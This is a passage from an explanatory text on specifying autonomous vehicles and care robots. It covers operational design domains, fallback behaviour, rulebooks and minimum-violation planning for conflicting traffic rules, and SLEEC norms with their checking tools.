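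These methods find assumptions that make the specification realisable, but those assumptions may be false. For the school bus, a program could produce the assumption that the lights never come on when the car is too close to stop, and someone who knows about buses would have to reject it.

### The operational design domain

For road vehicles, the best-developed list of assumptions is the operational design domain (ODD). In the UN definition that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces, an ODD belongs to a *feature* of an automated driving system, so one car can have different ODDs for motorway driving and parking.

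The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sets out how to describe an ODD and sorts the conditions into three groups. The examples on the right, for a small suburban shuttle, are invented.

| Group | What it covers | Shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zones; the type, shape, lanes, signs, edges and surface of the road; junctions; special and temporary structures | Two-lane streets with kerbs, no roundabouts |
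| Environmental conditions | Temperature, wind, rain, snow, particles in the air, light, connectivity | Daylight, no snow, rain up to 10 mm per hour |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users, and the vehicle itself | Cars, cyclists and pedestrians; own speed up to 47 km/h |

The standard has rules for including and excluding conditions, and for making one depend on another. For example, the shuttle's rain limit could be lower at higher speeds. The standard also calls for objective boundaries. If the limit were "no heavy rain", the operator and the manufacturer could disagree about what counts as heavy.

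ISO separates the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the set of conditions in the place where the vehicle will work. A council buying the shuttle might describe a town with snow in January and a roundabout by the station. Comparing that description with the ODD shows where the shuttle cannot go. ISO also acknowledges that no practical ODD definition will cover every attribute or event in the target domain. The shuttle's ODD doesn't list floods, loose horses or a street covered in foam, for example. The manufacturer has to say whether unlisted conditions like these count as inside or outside the ODD.

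### When it starts to rain

The shuttle must not drive in more than 10 mm of rain per hour, so it has to monitor how hard it is raining. ISO 34503 excludes monitoring requirements from its scope.

In Jackson and Zave's zoo example, the specification could not refer to entries because the turnstile sensed only pushes and coins. The shuttle has the same problem with rainfall. A common type of rain gauge has a small bucket that tips after every 0.2 mm of rain. At 10 mm per hour it tips once every 72 seconds, during which a shuttle moving at 13 m/s travels more than 900 metres. The wiper sensor responds faster, but it detects drops on the glass, and more drops hit the glass when the vehicle moves faster. Weather radar covers the whole town, but its readings are averages over an area and arrive some minutes late.

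Suppose that engineers combine these sources into an estimate that is almost always within 3 mm per hour of the truth. Suppose also that the shuttle may need two minutes to reach a good place to stop, and that rain in this town rarely gets heavier by more than 2 mm per hour each minute. To be off the road before the limit, the shuttle must react when the estimate reaches 10 − 3 − 4 = 3 mm per hour. In signal temporal logic, with time in seconds, the rule is

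G (estimate ≥ 3 → F[0,120] stopped)

An engineer can build to this specification because the shuttle has access to every quantity in it. But the shuttle now stops operating in fairly ordinary rain, although its designers meant it to handle three times as much. A better estimate and more places to stop would each close part of that gap.

Rain matters mainly because it reduces how far the cameras can see, so the engineers might set a limit on visibility instead. The shuttle could check visibility against a detailed map. If the map shows a sign that the cameras should detect from 60 metres and they detect it only at 30, the shuttle should slow down, whether the cause is rain, fog or dirt on the lens. This check is closer to what the school bus specification needs, a detector that works from 34 metres. It is still indirect, because a reflective sign is easier to see than a child in a dark coat.

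### What happens at the boundary

When the conditions no longer hold, the vehicle must perform a fallback manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. The UN regulation uses the term "mitigated risk condition", which is more accurate because a vehicle stopped in traffic is rarely at the lowest possible risk.

According to a summary of proposed guidance from GlobalAutoRegs, the UN requirements on driving set out when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how, or what the end state should be. The drafters expect a full stop with the parking brake on. The vehicle might stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder, leave the motorway or drive to the nearest parking space, and some of these are much more dangerous than others. "F stopped" doesn't distinguish between them, so a shuttle that stops in the middle lane satisfies it just as fully as one that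 drives to a car park.

The reporting rules have a similar gap. Manufacturers must report when a vehicle fails to reach the condition. However, SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from the engineering body to the UN drafters, points out that they need not report when a vehicle reaches it in an unsafe place, a term the regulation does not define. They also need not report conflicts with other traffic on the way there. Regulators who rely on these reports could miss many of the bad stops.

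Fallback also needs its own specification, with weaker assumptions than the one for normal driving. The shuttle pulls over because its cameras' range may have become too short for normal driving, so the proof that it can pull over safely must not assume the normal range. The proof could instead assume a shorter range and a lower speed, or rely on a route that the shuttle stored while conditions were good.

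### What other road users may do

An ODD can state that there will be cyclists, but not how they will ride. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes amending the UN guidance to correct a sentence that implied otherwise. IEEE 2846, a standard the engineering association IEEE published in 2022, partly fills this gap.

IEEE 2846 lists the quantities that a developer's safety model must make assumptions about to cover the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users in a set of common situations. These include how fast another road user may be moving, how hard the vehicle in front may brake, how sharply someone may change direction and how long they take to respond. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, for example, assumes a maximum braking rate for the car in front. The standard leaves the values to developers and regulators.

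The values given to the assumptions can matter more than which assumptions are listed. Suppose a car passes a parked van that could be hiding a child, and a child who steps out must cover 2 metres to reach the car's path. As before, the car reacts in 0.5 seconds and slows by 4 metres per second every second. The developer wants the car to have stopped by the time the child gets there.

| Assumed speed of the child | Time available | Greatest speed of the car |
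|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s (walking) | 1.33 s | 3.3 m/s (12 km/h) |
| 3 m/s (running) | 0.67 s | 0.7 m/s (2.4 km/h) |

Children run into roads, so the case in the second row is surely foreseeable. But a car designed for it would have to pass every parked van at half walking pace. Choosing the first row makes the car usable, but the guarantee then doesn't cover running children. Human drivers often pass parked vans at 30 km/h or more, faster than either row allows. They rely on most vans not hiding a child, and the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" does not specify how far a machine may rely on this too. Abeywickrama and colleagues warn that in city driving even the default assumptions about other people may be unclear, and that different choices of assumption could change the car's behaviour in kind as well as degree.

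### Describing the world by examples

UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, refers to automated driving systems as capable, by definition, of managing "all driving situations reasonably expected" within their ODD. To test this, developers need a list of the situations. They collect them in scenario catalogues, which describe how events unfold within the conditions that the ODD sets. ISO names four levels of detail:

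| Level | At the school bus |
|---|---|
| Functional | In ordinary words: the lights come on as the car approaches |
| Abstract | The same events in a language that a computer can read |
| Logical | Ranges: car at 5 to 13 m/s, lights come on when it is 0 to 60 metres away |
| Concrete | One case: 11 m/s and 22 metres |

Scenario languages let engineers describe scenarios at the more general levels and have software generate the concrete cases. In OpenSCENARIO DSL, from the industry association ASAM, the engineer names the road users, states what each does in sequence or at the same time, and adds constraints. Software then chooses values that satisfy the constraints. Scenic, which Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, Seshia and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds probabilities. A Scenic program might place the bus anywhere along a street, make the child more likely to stand near its door, and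 require that the bus be visible from the car. The computer then generates as many random scenes as the engineer wants.

A scenario usually describes only the situation, so it needs a separate test of success, such as G (flashing → ¬passing). Together they form a small contract for one kind of event. Scenarios are easier than formulas to discuss with police officers or bus drivers, but they provide little information about the cases between them. A car that stops correctly when the lights come on at 20 metres and at 40 will probably also stop correctly at 30, but that inference relies on a guess about its software.

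Computers can fill in many of the gaps. Six quantities with ten values each give a million concrete cases. If each case takes ten seconds to simulate, a thousand computers can run them all in under three hours. It is much harder to notice that a seventh quantity matters, such as the sun's position when it is low and directly behind the lights.

### Situations nobody has listed

ISO 26262 covers only failures, so it leaves out the detector that misses the lights in low sun. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise because a working system is not good enough for the situation, or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. It divides situations along two lines:

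| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The lights flash in clear weather and the car stops | Low sun hides the lights from the detector |
| Unknown | Nobody has thought of it, but the car copes | Nobody has thought of it, and the car does not cope |

Developers can deal with a known hazard by improving the detector, excluding low sun from the ODD or showing that the remaining risk is acceptable. Unknown hazards are harder to deal with because developers can't describe them until they find them. They can only search for them, through random simulation and driving on real roads, and then argue that few enough remain.

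Statistics can help with that argument. The Good-Turing method uses the number of things seen exactly once to estimate how often something new will turn up. Suppose a fleet has met 100,000 stopped buses and engineers have sorted these encounters into types, 40 of which have occurred only once. About 40 in 100,000 future encounters, or one in 2,500, should then be of a new type. A fleet that meets 10,000 stopped buses a day would see about four of these every day. The estimate depends on next year's streets resembling last year's and on how finely the engineers sort the encounters. It also doesn't show how many of the new types are dangerous.

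ISO 34503 requires developers to check how much of the ODD definition their test scenarios cover. This is worth doing, but it can't reveal situations the definition leaves out. Scenarios could cover every combination of road, rain and light in the shuttle's ODD without including a bus driver who waves cars past. Recordings of real traffic also have gaps. In the Munich motorway recordings, drivers never had to make room for an emergency vehicle. Recordings that last a few seconds each are bound to miss rare events, and longer ones would miss fewer.

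### How much of the world to cover

The simplest way to get a stronger guarantee is to assume more. The school bus car could promise to stop in time from 13 m/s because its specification assumed brakes that slow it by at least 4 metres per second every second. On ice that figure might be 1. The car first detects the lights at 34 metres and must stop 6 metres short of the bus, which leaves 28 metres. If the specification has to hold on ice as well, the speed v must satisfy

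0.5v + v² / 2 ≤ 28

so v can be at most 7 m/s, or about 25 km/h. The developer can assume only a quarter as much braking and have the car approach at 25 km/h wherever ice is possible, or exclude ice and let it approach at 47.

Excluding ice makes the proof easy, but the car must then recognise ice before it needs to brake, which may be harder than driving slowly. Each exclusion also reduces the share of trips the car can complete. If an ODD rules out ice, heavy rain, low sun and roadworks, and each occurs independently on 5% of trips, only about 81% of trips avoid all four. On the rest, the car must refuse to start or carry out a fallback manoeuvre, perhaps with passengers on board and no good place to stop.

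A specification that covers more of the world gives reviewers more to understand and contains more details that may be wrong. Abeywickrama and colleagues mention an infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a patient's bloodstream. Its specification produced a false result because it was incomplete, and the researchers who corrected it ended up with a "much more complex" one.

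## What should the system do when its rules conflict?

A delivery van has double-parked on a two-lane street with a solid centre line, and an automated car comes up behind it. Suppose the car has two rules, never to hit anything and never to cross the line:

G ¬hit ∧ G ¬cross

The car can obey both by stopping behind the van and staying there. Engineers usually add a goal as well. Sogokon and colleagues give the common form, a reach-avoid specification, in which the system must reach a target within a set time and stay safe throughout. If the car must be past the van within five minutes, the specification becomes

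F[0,300] past-van ∧ G ¬hit ∧ G ¬cross

Unless the van's driver comes back in time, no trajectory satisfies this. A planner that searches only for satisfying trajectories then returns no trajectory, not even the least bad one.

One remedy is to write an exception into the rule. British drivers may cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. But Abeywickrama and colleagues note that driving rules have many exceptions and that the context determines which rules conflict. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues estimate that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, which makes 19,900 pairs that might conflict in some situation. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), Halder, Kiltz and colleagues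 say it is often intractable to list every combination in advance. Most researchers therefore give the rules priorities and have the car resolve each conflict as it arises.

### Rulebooks

Censi and colleagues developed rulebooks at the driverless-car company nuTonomy. Each rule in a rulebook gives every possible outcome a violation score, which is zero if the car obeys the rule and increases with the severity of the violation. For a speed limit, the score might be the number of seconds spent above it. For hitting people, it might be the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so a car that can't avoid a collision still slows down as much as possible. No outcome is ruled out entirely, so the car always has a least bad choice.

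The rulebook then puts the rules in order of priority. The order can be partial: one rule may outrank another, two may have equal rank, or the rulebook may leave them incomparable. It ranks trajectories as follows:

*Trajectory x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less badly.*

Here are three ways to deal with the van, with invented scores:

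| Trajectory | Collision risk | Time over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the van to leave | 0 | 0 s | 1,200 s |
| Edge out and pass slowly | 1 in 10 million | 8 s | 15 s |
| Pull out and pass quickly | 1 in 1 million | 4 s | 2 s |

If collision risk outranks line crossing and line crossing outranks delay, the car waits, because waiting has the lowest collision risk. Even if the van has broken down and the delay grows to hours, the ranking of the three trajectories stays the same, because under a strict order delay matters only when trajectories tie on every rule above it.

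Censi and colleagues avoid this in a similar example, with an obstacle in the lane, by giving the highest rank to a rule against being stuck behind it, so their car passes. The order of the other rules determines how it passes. In their experiments, the car stayed in its lane and passed close to a stationary vehicle when lane keeping outranked clearance, and crossed the lane boundary when clearance came first. But this example has no rule about collision risk. If an engineer adds one at the top and scores it by the probability of a collision, the car waits again.

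### Exchange rates and thresholds

The most common way to set priorities, according to Halder and colleagues, is to give each rule a weight and add up the scores. Suppose that each second over the line counts as much as 10 seconds of delay, and one collision as much as 100 million seconds, or about three years. Waiting then scores 1,200, passing slowly scores 10 + 80 + 15 = 105, and passing quickly scores 100 + 40 + 2 = 142. The car chooses the lowest score, so it edges out and passes slowly. If the van were leaving in a minute, waiting would score only 60 and the car would wait.

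The exchange rate need not be precise here, because passing slowly is the best option at any value between about 2 and 350 years of delay per collision. But the same rate applies everywhere else. At three years per collision, the car would accept a collision risk of about 1 in 28,000 to save an hour, about 360 times the risk of edging past the van. Halder and colleagues add that suitable weights depend heavily on the scenario and take a lot of tuning. The same difficulty affects the weights in a reward from which a system learns. Weighted sums also miss some compromises. If three trajectories score (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0) on two rules, no choice of weights gives the middle one the lowest weighted sum.

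A third approach keeps the order but stops counting small violations. In the risk-aware rulebooks of Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, each rule has a measure of risk and a threshold, and its score is

max(risk − threshold, 0)

With a threshold of 1 in 5 million for collisions, waiting and passing slowly both score zero on the top rule, while passing quickly does not. The car still waits behind the van, because waiting scores better on line crossing. If the engineer also tolerates 10 seconds over the line, the two options tie on that rule as well, and the car passes slowly because that causes less delay.

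### How a planner computes the choice

Minimum-violation planning requires the system to reach its goal, even if it must break rules to do so. In *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013) score each rule by how long the car breaks it, multiplied by the rule's priority. They sort the rules into ranked classes, add up the scores within each class and compare routes class by class, starting with the highest. They use travel time only to choose between routes that tie in every class.

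Their software turns this into a shortest-path problem. It represents each rule as a state machine that accepts the traces obeying the rule, then adds transitions that let the machine accept any other trace with a penalty. It combines these machines with a graph of movements the car can physically make. The path with the lowest total penalty is the route that breaks the rules least. The software builds the graph by random sampling, and the researchers proved that the result converges to the best route as the graph grows.

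In the van example, this method does not let the car wait forever. If the line rule is the only one the car has to break, the method chooses the quick pass, because the car spends 4 seconds over the line instead of 8. Because the car must arrive, it will also break any ranked rule if necessary. An engineer therefore has to keep a rule such as "do not hit people" outside the ranking as an absolute limit, and the planner may then find no route.

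The goal can instead take a place in the order. In signal temporal logic, a ranked list for the van might be:

1. Safety: always stay at least 1 metre from other road users.
2. Target: be past the van within 300 seconds.
3. Comfort: never brake or accelerate by more than 2 m/s².

The line rule would rank somewhere below reaching the target. Robustness values serve as the violation scores. Waiting fails the second requirement, so it ranks below any pass that keeps enough distance. Among those passes, comfort favours the gentler one. Halder and colleagues use a similar list for a car behind a broken-down vehicle. In the worst of their example trajectories the car collides, and in the best it passes the vehicle and returns to its lane. In another, the car travels furthest but never returns to its lane, so that trajectory ranks below the best.

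Planners commonly solve one optimisation problem for each requirement in turn, with each solution limiting the next, so planning takes longer as requirements are added. Halder and colleagues instead round each violation to one of a set of levels and combine the levels into a single number, with the top requirement in the leading position. They use binary digits, but the idea is the same in decimal. If waiting has a violation level of 0 for safety, 9 for target and 0 for comfort, its number is 090. A gentle pass might get 002 and an abrupt one 006. The planner chooses the trajectory with the smallest number, which a solver built for a single objective can find. Rounding makes trajectories at the same level count as equal, so a trivial difference in safety need not decide the outcome.

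When rules have thresholds, the algorithm in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) keeps every policy that meets the first rule's threshold, then applies the second rule to those policies, and so on. If no policy meets a threshold, it keeps those that come closest. It can rarely do this exactly in the time available, so it also reports a bound on how far its answer might be from the best one. Guaranteeing that bound requires a known limit on how quickly risk can change between similar policies.

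### Do people rank the rules in the same way?

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, tested a rulebook against human judgement. They simulated 92 traffic scenarios, each with several ways for the car to drive through. Sixty-five people, all with more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, watched pairs of videos and chose the more reasonable driving. They made 40,560 choices over 1,682 pairs. Experts had ranked 14 rules without seeing these data, and the researchers also trained several statistical models on the same rule scores:

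| Method | Agreement with the crowd's overall preference |
|---|---|
| Median annotator | 84.1% |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 82.3% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 79.1% |
| Rulebook, with a decision tree where it had no preference | 78.4% |

The rulebook and the weighted sum performed too similarly to tell from these data which is better. Both did reasonably well, given how often the annotators disagreed with one another. However, on the pairs where more than 90% of annotators made the same choice, the rulebook matched that choice only 86.8% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the random forest. Some of the rulebook's errors are therefore real mistakes about what people want.

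One of those mistakes resembles the van problem. The car could either pass far too close to a vehicle on its right or stray slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranked staying on the correct side above clearance, so it rated the close pass as better, but all 14 annotators preferred straying. Helou and colleagues suggested ignoring small violations of a higher-ranked rule, as risk-aware rulebooks now do. The learned models made a worse mistake in another scenario, where the random forest and the logistic regression both rated hitting a pedestrian as better than hitting a vehicle. The rulebook and 29 of 34 annotators rated hitting the vehicle as better.

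These judgements are based on videos set in sunny weather, without cyclists or traffic lights. The other road users did not react to the car, and the videos did not always show clearly whether a collision had happened.

Researchers have more recently tried to learn the order. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) put 19 rules into ranked groups, such as safety-critical rules and passenger comfort. The resulting rulebook agreed with the same crowd 80.9% of the time. When they kept safety first but reordered the other groups separately for each scenario, agreement rose to about 86%. They appear to have scored each order on the same judgements they had fitted it to, so the improvement would probably be smaller on a new street. The rules' definitions matter too. Requiring only the car's centre, rather than the whole car, to stay on the correct side of the road changed the rulebook's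 preference in 69 pairs.

Other researchers have audited existing scores. *DriveCritic* (2025) collects 5,730 pairs of trajectories, including many where a rule-based score and human preference disagree. *DriveJudge* (2026) argues that many of these pairs show two equally acceptable ways to drive, so forcing a choice between them adds noise. It instead labels single trajectories as reasonable or not. In one example, nudging across a double yellow line because of a stopped truck is labelled reasonable, and in another, staying in the opposite lane too long is labelled unreasonable. This suggests a limit on how long a car may stay over the line, which neither a ban on crossing nor a simple ranking of rules provides.

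### The market square

Suppose the car has now entered a market square at noon and is surrounded by shoppers. Any movement carries some risk of touching someone, so under strict priority the car stays still until the market closes. A human driver would creep forward at walking pace, and most people would step aside.

Caution can also change what people do. Wongpiromsarn's main example has a car travelling at 15 m/s towards a group of people on the pavement, 25 metres ahead. The model assumes a 0.1% chance that someone steps out whatever the car does, and a further 0.9% chance that someone steps out if the car slows, because they think it is giving way. The collision score is the square of the speed at impact:

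| The car's action | Chance of collision | Score if it happens | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | – | 0 |
| Keep its speed and move 1 metre sideways | 0 | – | 0 |

Slowing gently has by far the worst expected score, although it looks cautious. Strict priority would make the car either brake hard or move over for every group on a pavement. Moving over looks ideal partly because the example has no oncoming traffic. Wongpiromsarn mentions a real case in Romania in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid someone who had fallen onto the road.

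The same score gives a rough test for the market square. If the car creeps forward at 1 m/s with a 1% chance of touching someone, its expected score is 0.01, far below the 0.225 for driving past the pavement at 15 m/s. A company that accepts the higher risk but forbids the lower one is hard to defend on safety grounds, particularly if the stationary car is blocking an ambulance. But the score gives very little weight to a slow bump, and a wheel at walking pace can injure someone who has fallen. It also leaves out whether pushing through a crowd is acceptable, which is partly a conflict between ethical norms.

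Human judgements give some support to moving steadily. In one of Chang and colleagues' scenarios, several pedestrians came close to the car. The default rulebook ranked swerving away higher because it kept more distance, but most annotators wanted the car to hold its course. The researchers suggest this was because the pedestrians had caused the lack of space. The scenario did not involve a packed square, where it would usually have been better to take another street. An operational design domain can exclude market squares, though a crowd can still form around a car that has stopped somewhere else.

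### Who should set the priorities?

Although Censi and colleagues worked for a developer, they argue that engineers should not choose the priorities that concern safety and liability. They want national and global regulations to set these after an informed public debate, and manufacturers to decide the rest. They put human safety at the top but regard the order of the other groups as open to discussion.

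In one of their experiments, two vehicles suddenly appear 12 metres ahead, one in the opposite lane and one driving the wrong way in the car's own lane, and the car cannot avoid hitting one of them. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to brake and so hits the other vehicle more slowly. If avoiding collisions for which it would be at fault takes priority, it stays in its lane and crashes at a higher speed. As with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the second ranking suits the manufacturer, but the people in both vehicles might well prefer the first.

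Developers are still well placed to order the lower-ranked rules, because they know how their own car brakes and what its passengers find uncomfortable. Chang and colleagues go further and let users of their benchmark reorder whole groups of rules to suit the context. For an ambulance on duty, for example, users might rank progress above keeping to the correct side of the road. This flexibility is useful, but someone must specify when each order applies, and an outside reviewer has more to check.

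Surveys of the public can reveal mistakes that experts miss, as the 14 annotators did, but they are a weaker basis for ordering the rules. The annotators in *The Reasonable Crowd* were all experienced drivers, and people who mostly walk might rank clearance differently. A majority can also prefer something unfair to a small group.

Wongpiromsarn describes a possible division of labour in which a regulator supplies the ranked rules for judging behaviour afterwards, and the designer adds risk measures and thresholds for planning. This would leave much of the decision to the designer. In the pavement example, the order of the rules stays the same, but the car's behaviour changes with the designer's choices. If the designer accepts a 1-in-1,000 chance of collision, the car drives on at full speed. With a stricter limit, it brakes hard or moves over, depending on how far the designer lets it leave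 its lane. A regulator who wants to control that choice has to set the safety thresholds too.

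## Can ethical and social norms be written as requirements?

Priorities are useful only once someone has written the rules, and people expect machines to respect many norms that are not in any traffic code. In home care, for example, a human carer closes the curtains before helping someone undress and asks before going ahead, usually without being told to. Researchers based mainly at the University of York have developed a way to write such norms down as SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules.

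### From principle to rule

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) explains the method through the example of a robot that helps people dress at home. The robot has cameras, understands speech and can operate the curtains.

Townsend and colleagues begin with a list of principles. They take seven duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, including justice and not harming others, and add principles from law, professional codes and AI ethics guidelines, such as privacy and autonomy. They leave the list unranked because they think a principle's importance depends on the situation.

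"Respect autonomy" doesn't tell a robot what to do. A group that might include ethicists, lawyers, carers, users and engineers therefore chooses a proxy for each principle, something definite that can stand in for it. Obtaining consent and following instructions are proxies for autonomy. The group then matches the proxies to the robot's abilities. This robot can understand spoken instructions, which leads to a default rule:

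*When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, the robot opens the curtains.*

Next, the group looks for cases in which obeying this rule would damage another principle. If the user is undressed, people outside might see in. The group decides that privacy matters more here and adds an exception:

*unless the user is undressed, in which case it keeps them closed and explains why,*

The group then checks the longer rule in the same way. A refusal might upset the user badly, so it adds another exception:

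*unless the user is highly distressed, in which case the robot opens the curtains.*

Here is what the robot does after each round:

| The user who asks is | Default rule | With one exception | With two exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dressed | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| Undressed and calm | Opens | Refuses and explains | Refuses and explains |
| Undressed and highly distressed | Opens | Refuses and explains | Opens |

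More exceptions are easy to find. Townsend and colleagues mention that the robot could open the curtains without exposing anyone at night if the lights are off. They suggest that the group stop when further exceptions would no longer increase its confidence in the rule.

### Giving the rules an exact meaning

Getir Yaman and colleagues published a small language for such rules in 2023. A simple version of the curtain rule looks like this:

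when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes unless underDressed

The capitalised words are events, which happen at an instant, and *underDressed* is a measure, a value the robot can read at any time. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines exactly which traces obey a rule. A trace obeys this one if the curtains open within 30 minutes of every request made while *underDressed* is false.

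Under this definition, the rule has two gaps that are easy to miss in the English. First, it doesn't specify what the robot must do when the "unless" condition holds, so the robot is free to open the curtains when the user is undressed. The longer rule above avoids this by requiring the robot not to open them. Second, the rule takes into account whether the user is undressed only at the moment of the request. If the user asks while dressed and begins to undress ten minutes later, with the curtains still closed, the robot must open them within the next 20 minutes, even if the user is undressed for all of that time.

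Software can search for such faults. Feng and colleagues' tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the rules into a form of first-order logic and has a solver look for particular traces:

| Fault | How the tool recognises it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | No trace breaks this rule while obeying all the others | Other rules already make the robot open the curtains within 20 minutes |
| Conflict | In some situation, every possible continuation breaks a rule | Another rule forbids opening the curtains for 40 minutes after a request |
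| Over-restriction | No trace that obeys the rules includes something the robot should be able to do | The robot should stay with a fallen user for 30 minutes, but must call support within 10 and leave within 15 minutes of the call |
| Missing case | Some trace obeys every rule and still includes something harmful | The curtains open while the user is undressed |

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a second tool, SLEEC-TK. It translates the rules into a process algebra with a clock and compares them two at a time. They apply both tools to a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Two of its rules are:

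- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call within 4 minutes.

Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The robot must call for help by minute 3, but it isn't allowed to call until minute 4 because the user refused. SLEEC-TK detects this conflict. LEGOS-SLEEC finds a different fault in the second rule. An unconscious person can't assent, so the rule stops the robot from calling for help for the people who most need it.

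Calinescu and colleagues correct the second fault by applying the ban only when the person is responsive. The robot then needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether anyone answers. To remove the conflict, they shorten the ban from 4 minutes to 1, so that the robot can call between minutes 1 and 3. This works, but the rules now permit the call a minute after the user refuses it. An exception for smoke would have protected the user's autonomy better. People still have to notice losses like this one, even though the tools can detect conflicts between rules.

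SLEEC-TK can also check a design against the rules. In one candidate design, if the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, the robot prioritised finishing that task. The tool produced a trace in which the robot called for help after five minutes, although the rule allows only four.

### What the case studies found

For Feng and colleagues' study, an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules for nine systems. These included the dressing robot, a hospital triage system, a factory robot and a system that protects forests from pests and disease. The experts reviewed the rules by hand before running the tool, which still found many faults:

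| Fault | Number found |
|---|---|
| Missing cases | 38 |
| Conflicts in particular situations | 20 |
| Redundant rules | 8 |
| Over-restrictions | 2 |

The experts dismissed six more reports as spurious. No rule conflicted with the others in every situation, probably because the manual review had caught such cases.

All nine systems had missing cases. However, the tool looks only for harms that someone has listed, so it would catch the curtain fault only if someone had listed "the curtains open while the user is undressed". The experts also had to argue about whether some of the reported behaviour was bad, such as letting patients disconnect the sensors that track their health. The people who wrote the rules also co-wrote the paper, though they worked separately from those who built the tool.

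*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports only 40 faults in what appear to be the same 233 rules, and Feng and colleagues' own abstract gives 62, so the totals are approximate. Kolyakov and colleagues also simplified the tool's explanations, which had listed the value of every measure at every moment. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer all resolved faults faster with the new version. This is weak evidence, because only four people took part and each used the two versions on different systems, but it is plausible that the simpler explanations save time.

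Language models can help with explanations too. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) presents SLEEC-LLM, which restates a model checker's counterexamples in ordinary language. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) uses a language model earlier in the process, to find relations between a system's abilities that experts had assumed but not written down. This help makes it easier for lawyers or nurses to take part, but they still have to decide whether the behaviour is acceptable.

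### Applying the rules while the robot works

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents software that enforces SLEEC rules during operation. One part turns sensor data into conditions such as "the user is not exercising", another works out which response the rules require, and a third instructs the robot. Developers can change the rules while the system runs.

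One set of nine rules covers a robot that helps diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre with diet and exercise. In 750 test cases with random conditions, the software always chose the expected response, taking 76 milliseconds on average. The tests supplied the conditions directly, so no robot had to judge whether a patient was in pain. They are good evidence that the software follows the rules, but not that the rules are right. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) translates such rules into classical logic so that standard solvers can handle them, and states that a full ethical review of the system remains essential.

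One of the nine rules shows why. When a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages them instead. If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they want, and if the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues intend the robot to consider physical problems only after encouraging the patient, to prevent unnecessary interruptions. They leave severe problems to other software. A nurse might well want the robot to stop as soon as something hurts, but the four experts De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed about the rules were all researchers in computing-related fields who had published on SLEEC methods.

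### Other ways to write norms

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, is much older. Georg Henrik von Wright founded its modern form in 1951. It writes O p for "it ought to be that p". The temporal formula G ¬open is false of any trace in which the curtains open, whereas O ¬open can remain true after the robot has opened them. This should make it possible to reason about what a robot ought to do once it has already broken a rule, but that turns out to be difficult. Here is a puzzle that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963, adapted to the curtains:

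1. The robot ought not to open the curtains.
2. It ought to be that, if the robot does not open the curtains, it does not warn the user that they are open.
3. If the robot opens the curtains, it ought to warn the user.
4. The robot opens the curtains.

The four statements contradict each other in standard deontic logic, although they seem compatible. The first two imply that the robot ought not to warn the user, the last two imply that it ought to, and the logic doesn't allow both obligations. Logicians have since proposed many repairs. The SLEEC language handles part of the problem more simply, with an "otherwise" clause that gives a fallback response when the robot misses a deadline.

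In 2016, Louise Dennis and colleagues verified the ethical choices of agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. When an agent has no ordinary plan that works, it considers others, each labelled with the principles it would violate, and a ranking of those principles determines which plan is least bad. A model checker then verifies that the agent never chooses a plan when it believes a better one is available. As with the agent at the school bus, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the agent's beliefs, and here it also depends on the accuracy of the labels. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) still listed as an open question how to specify properties for verifying ethical reasoning.

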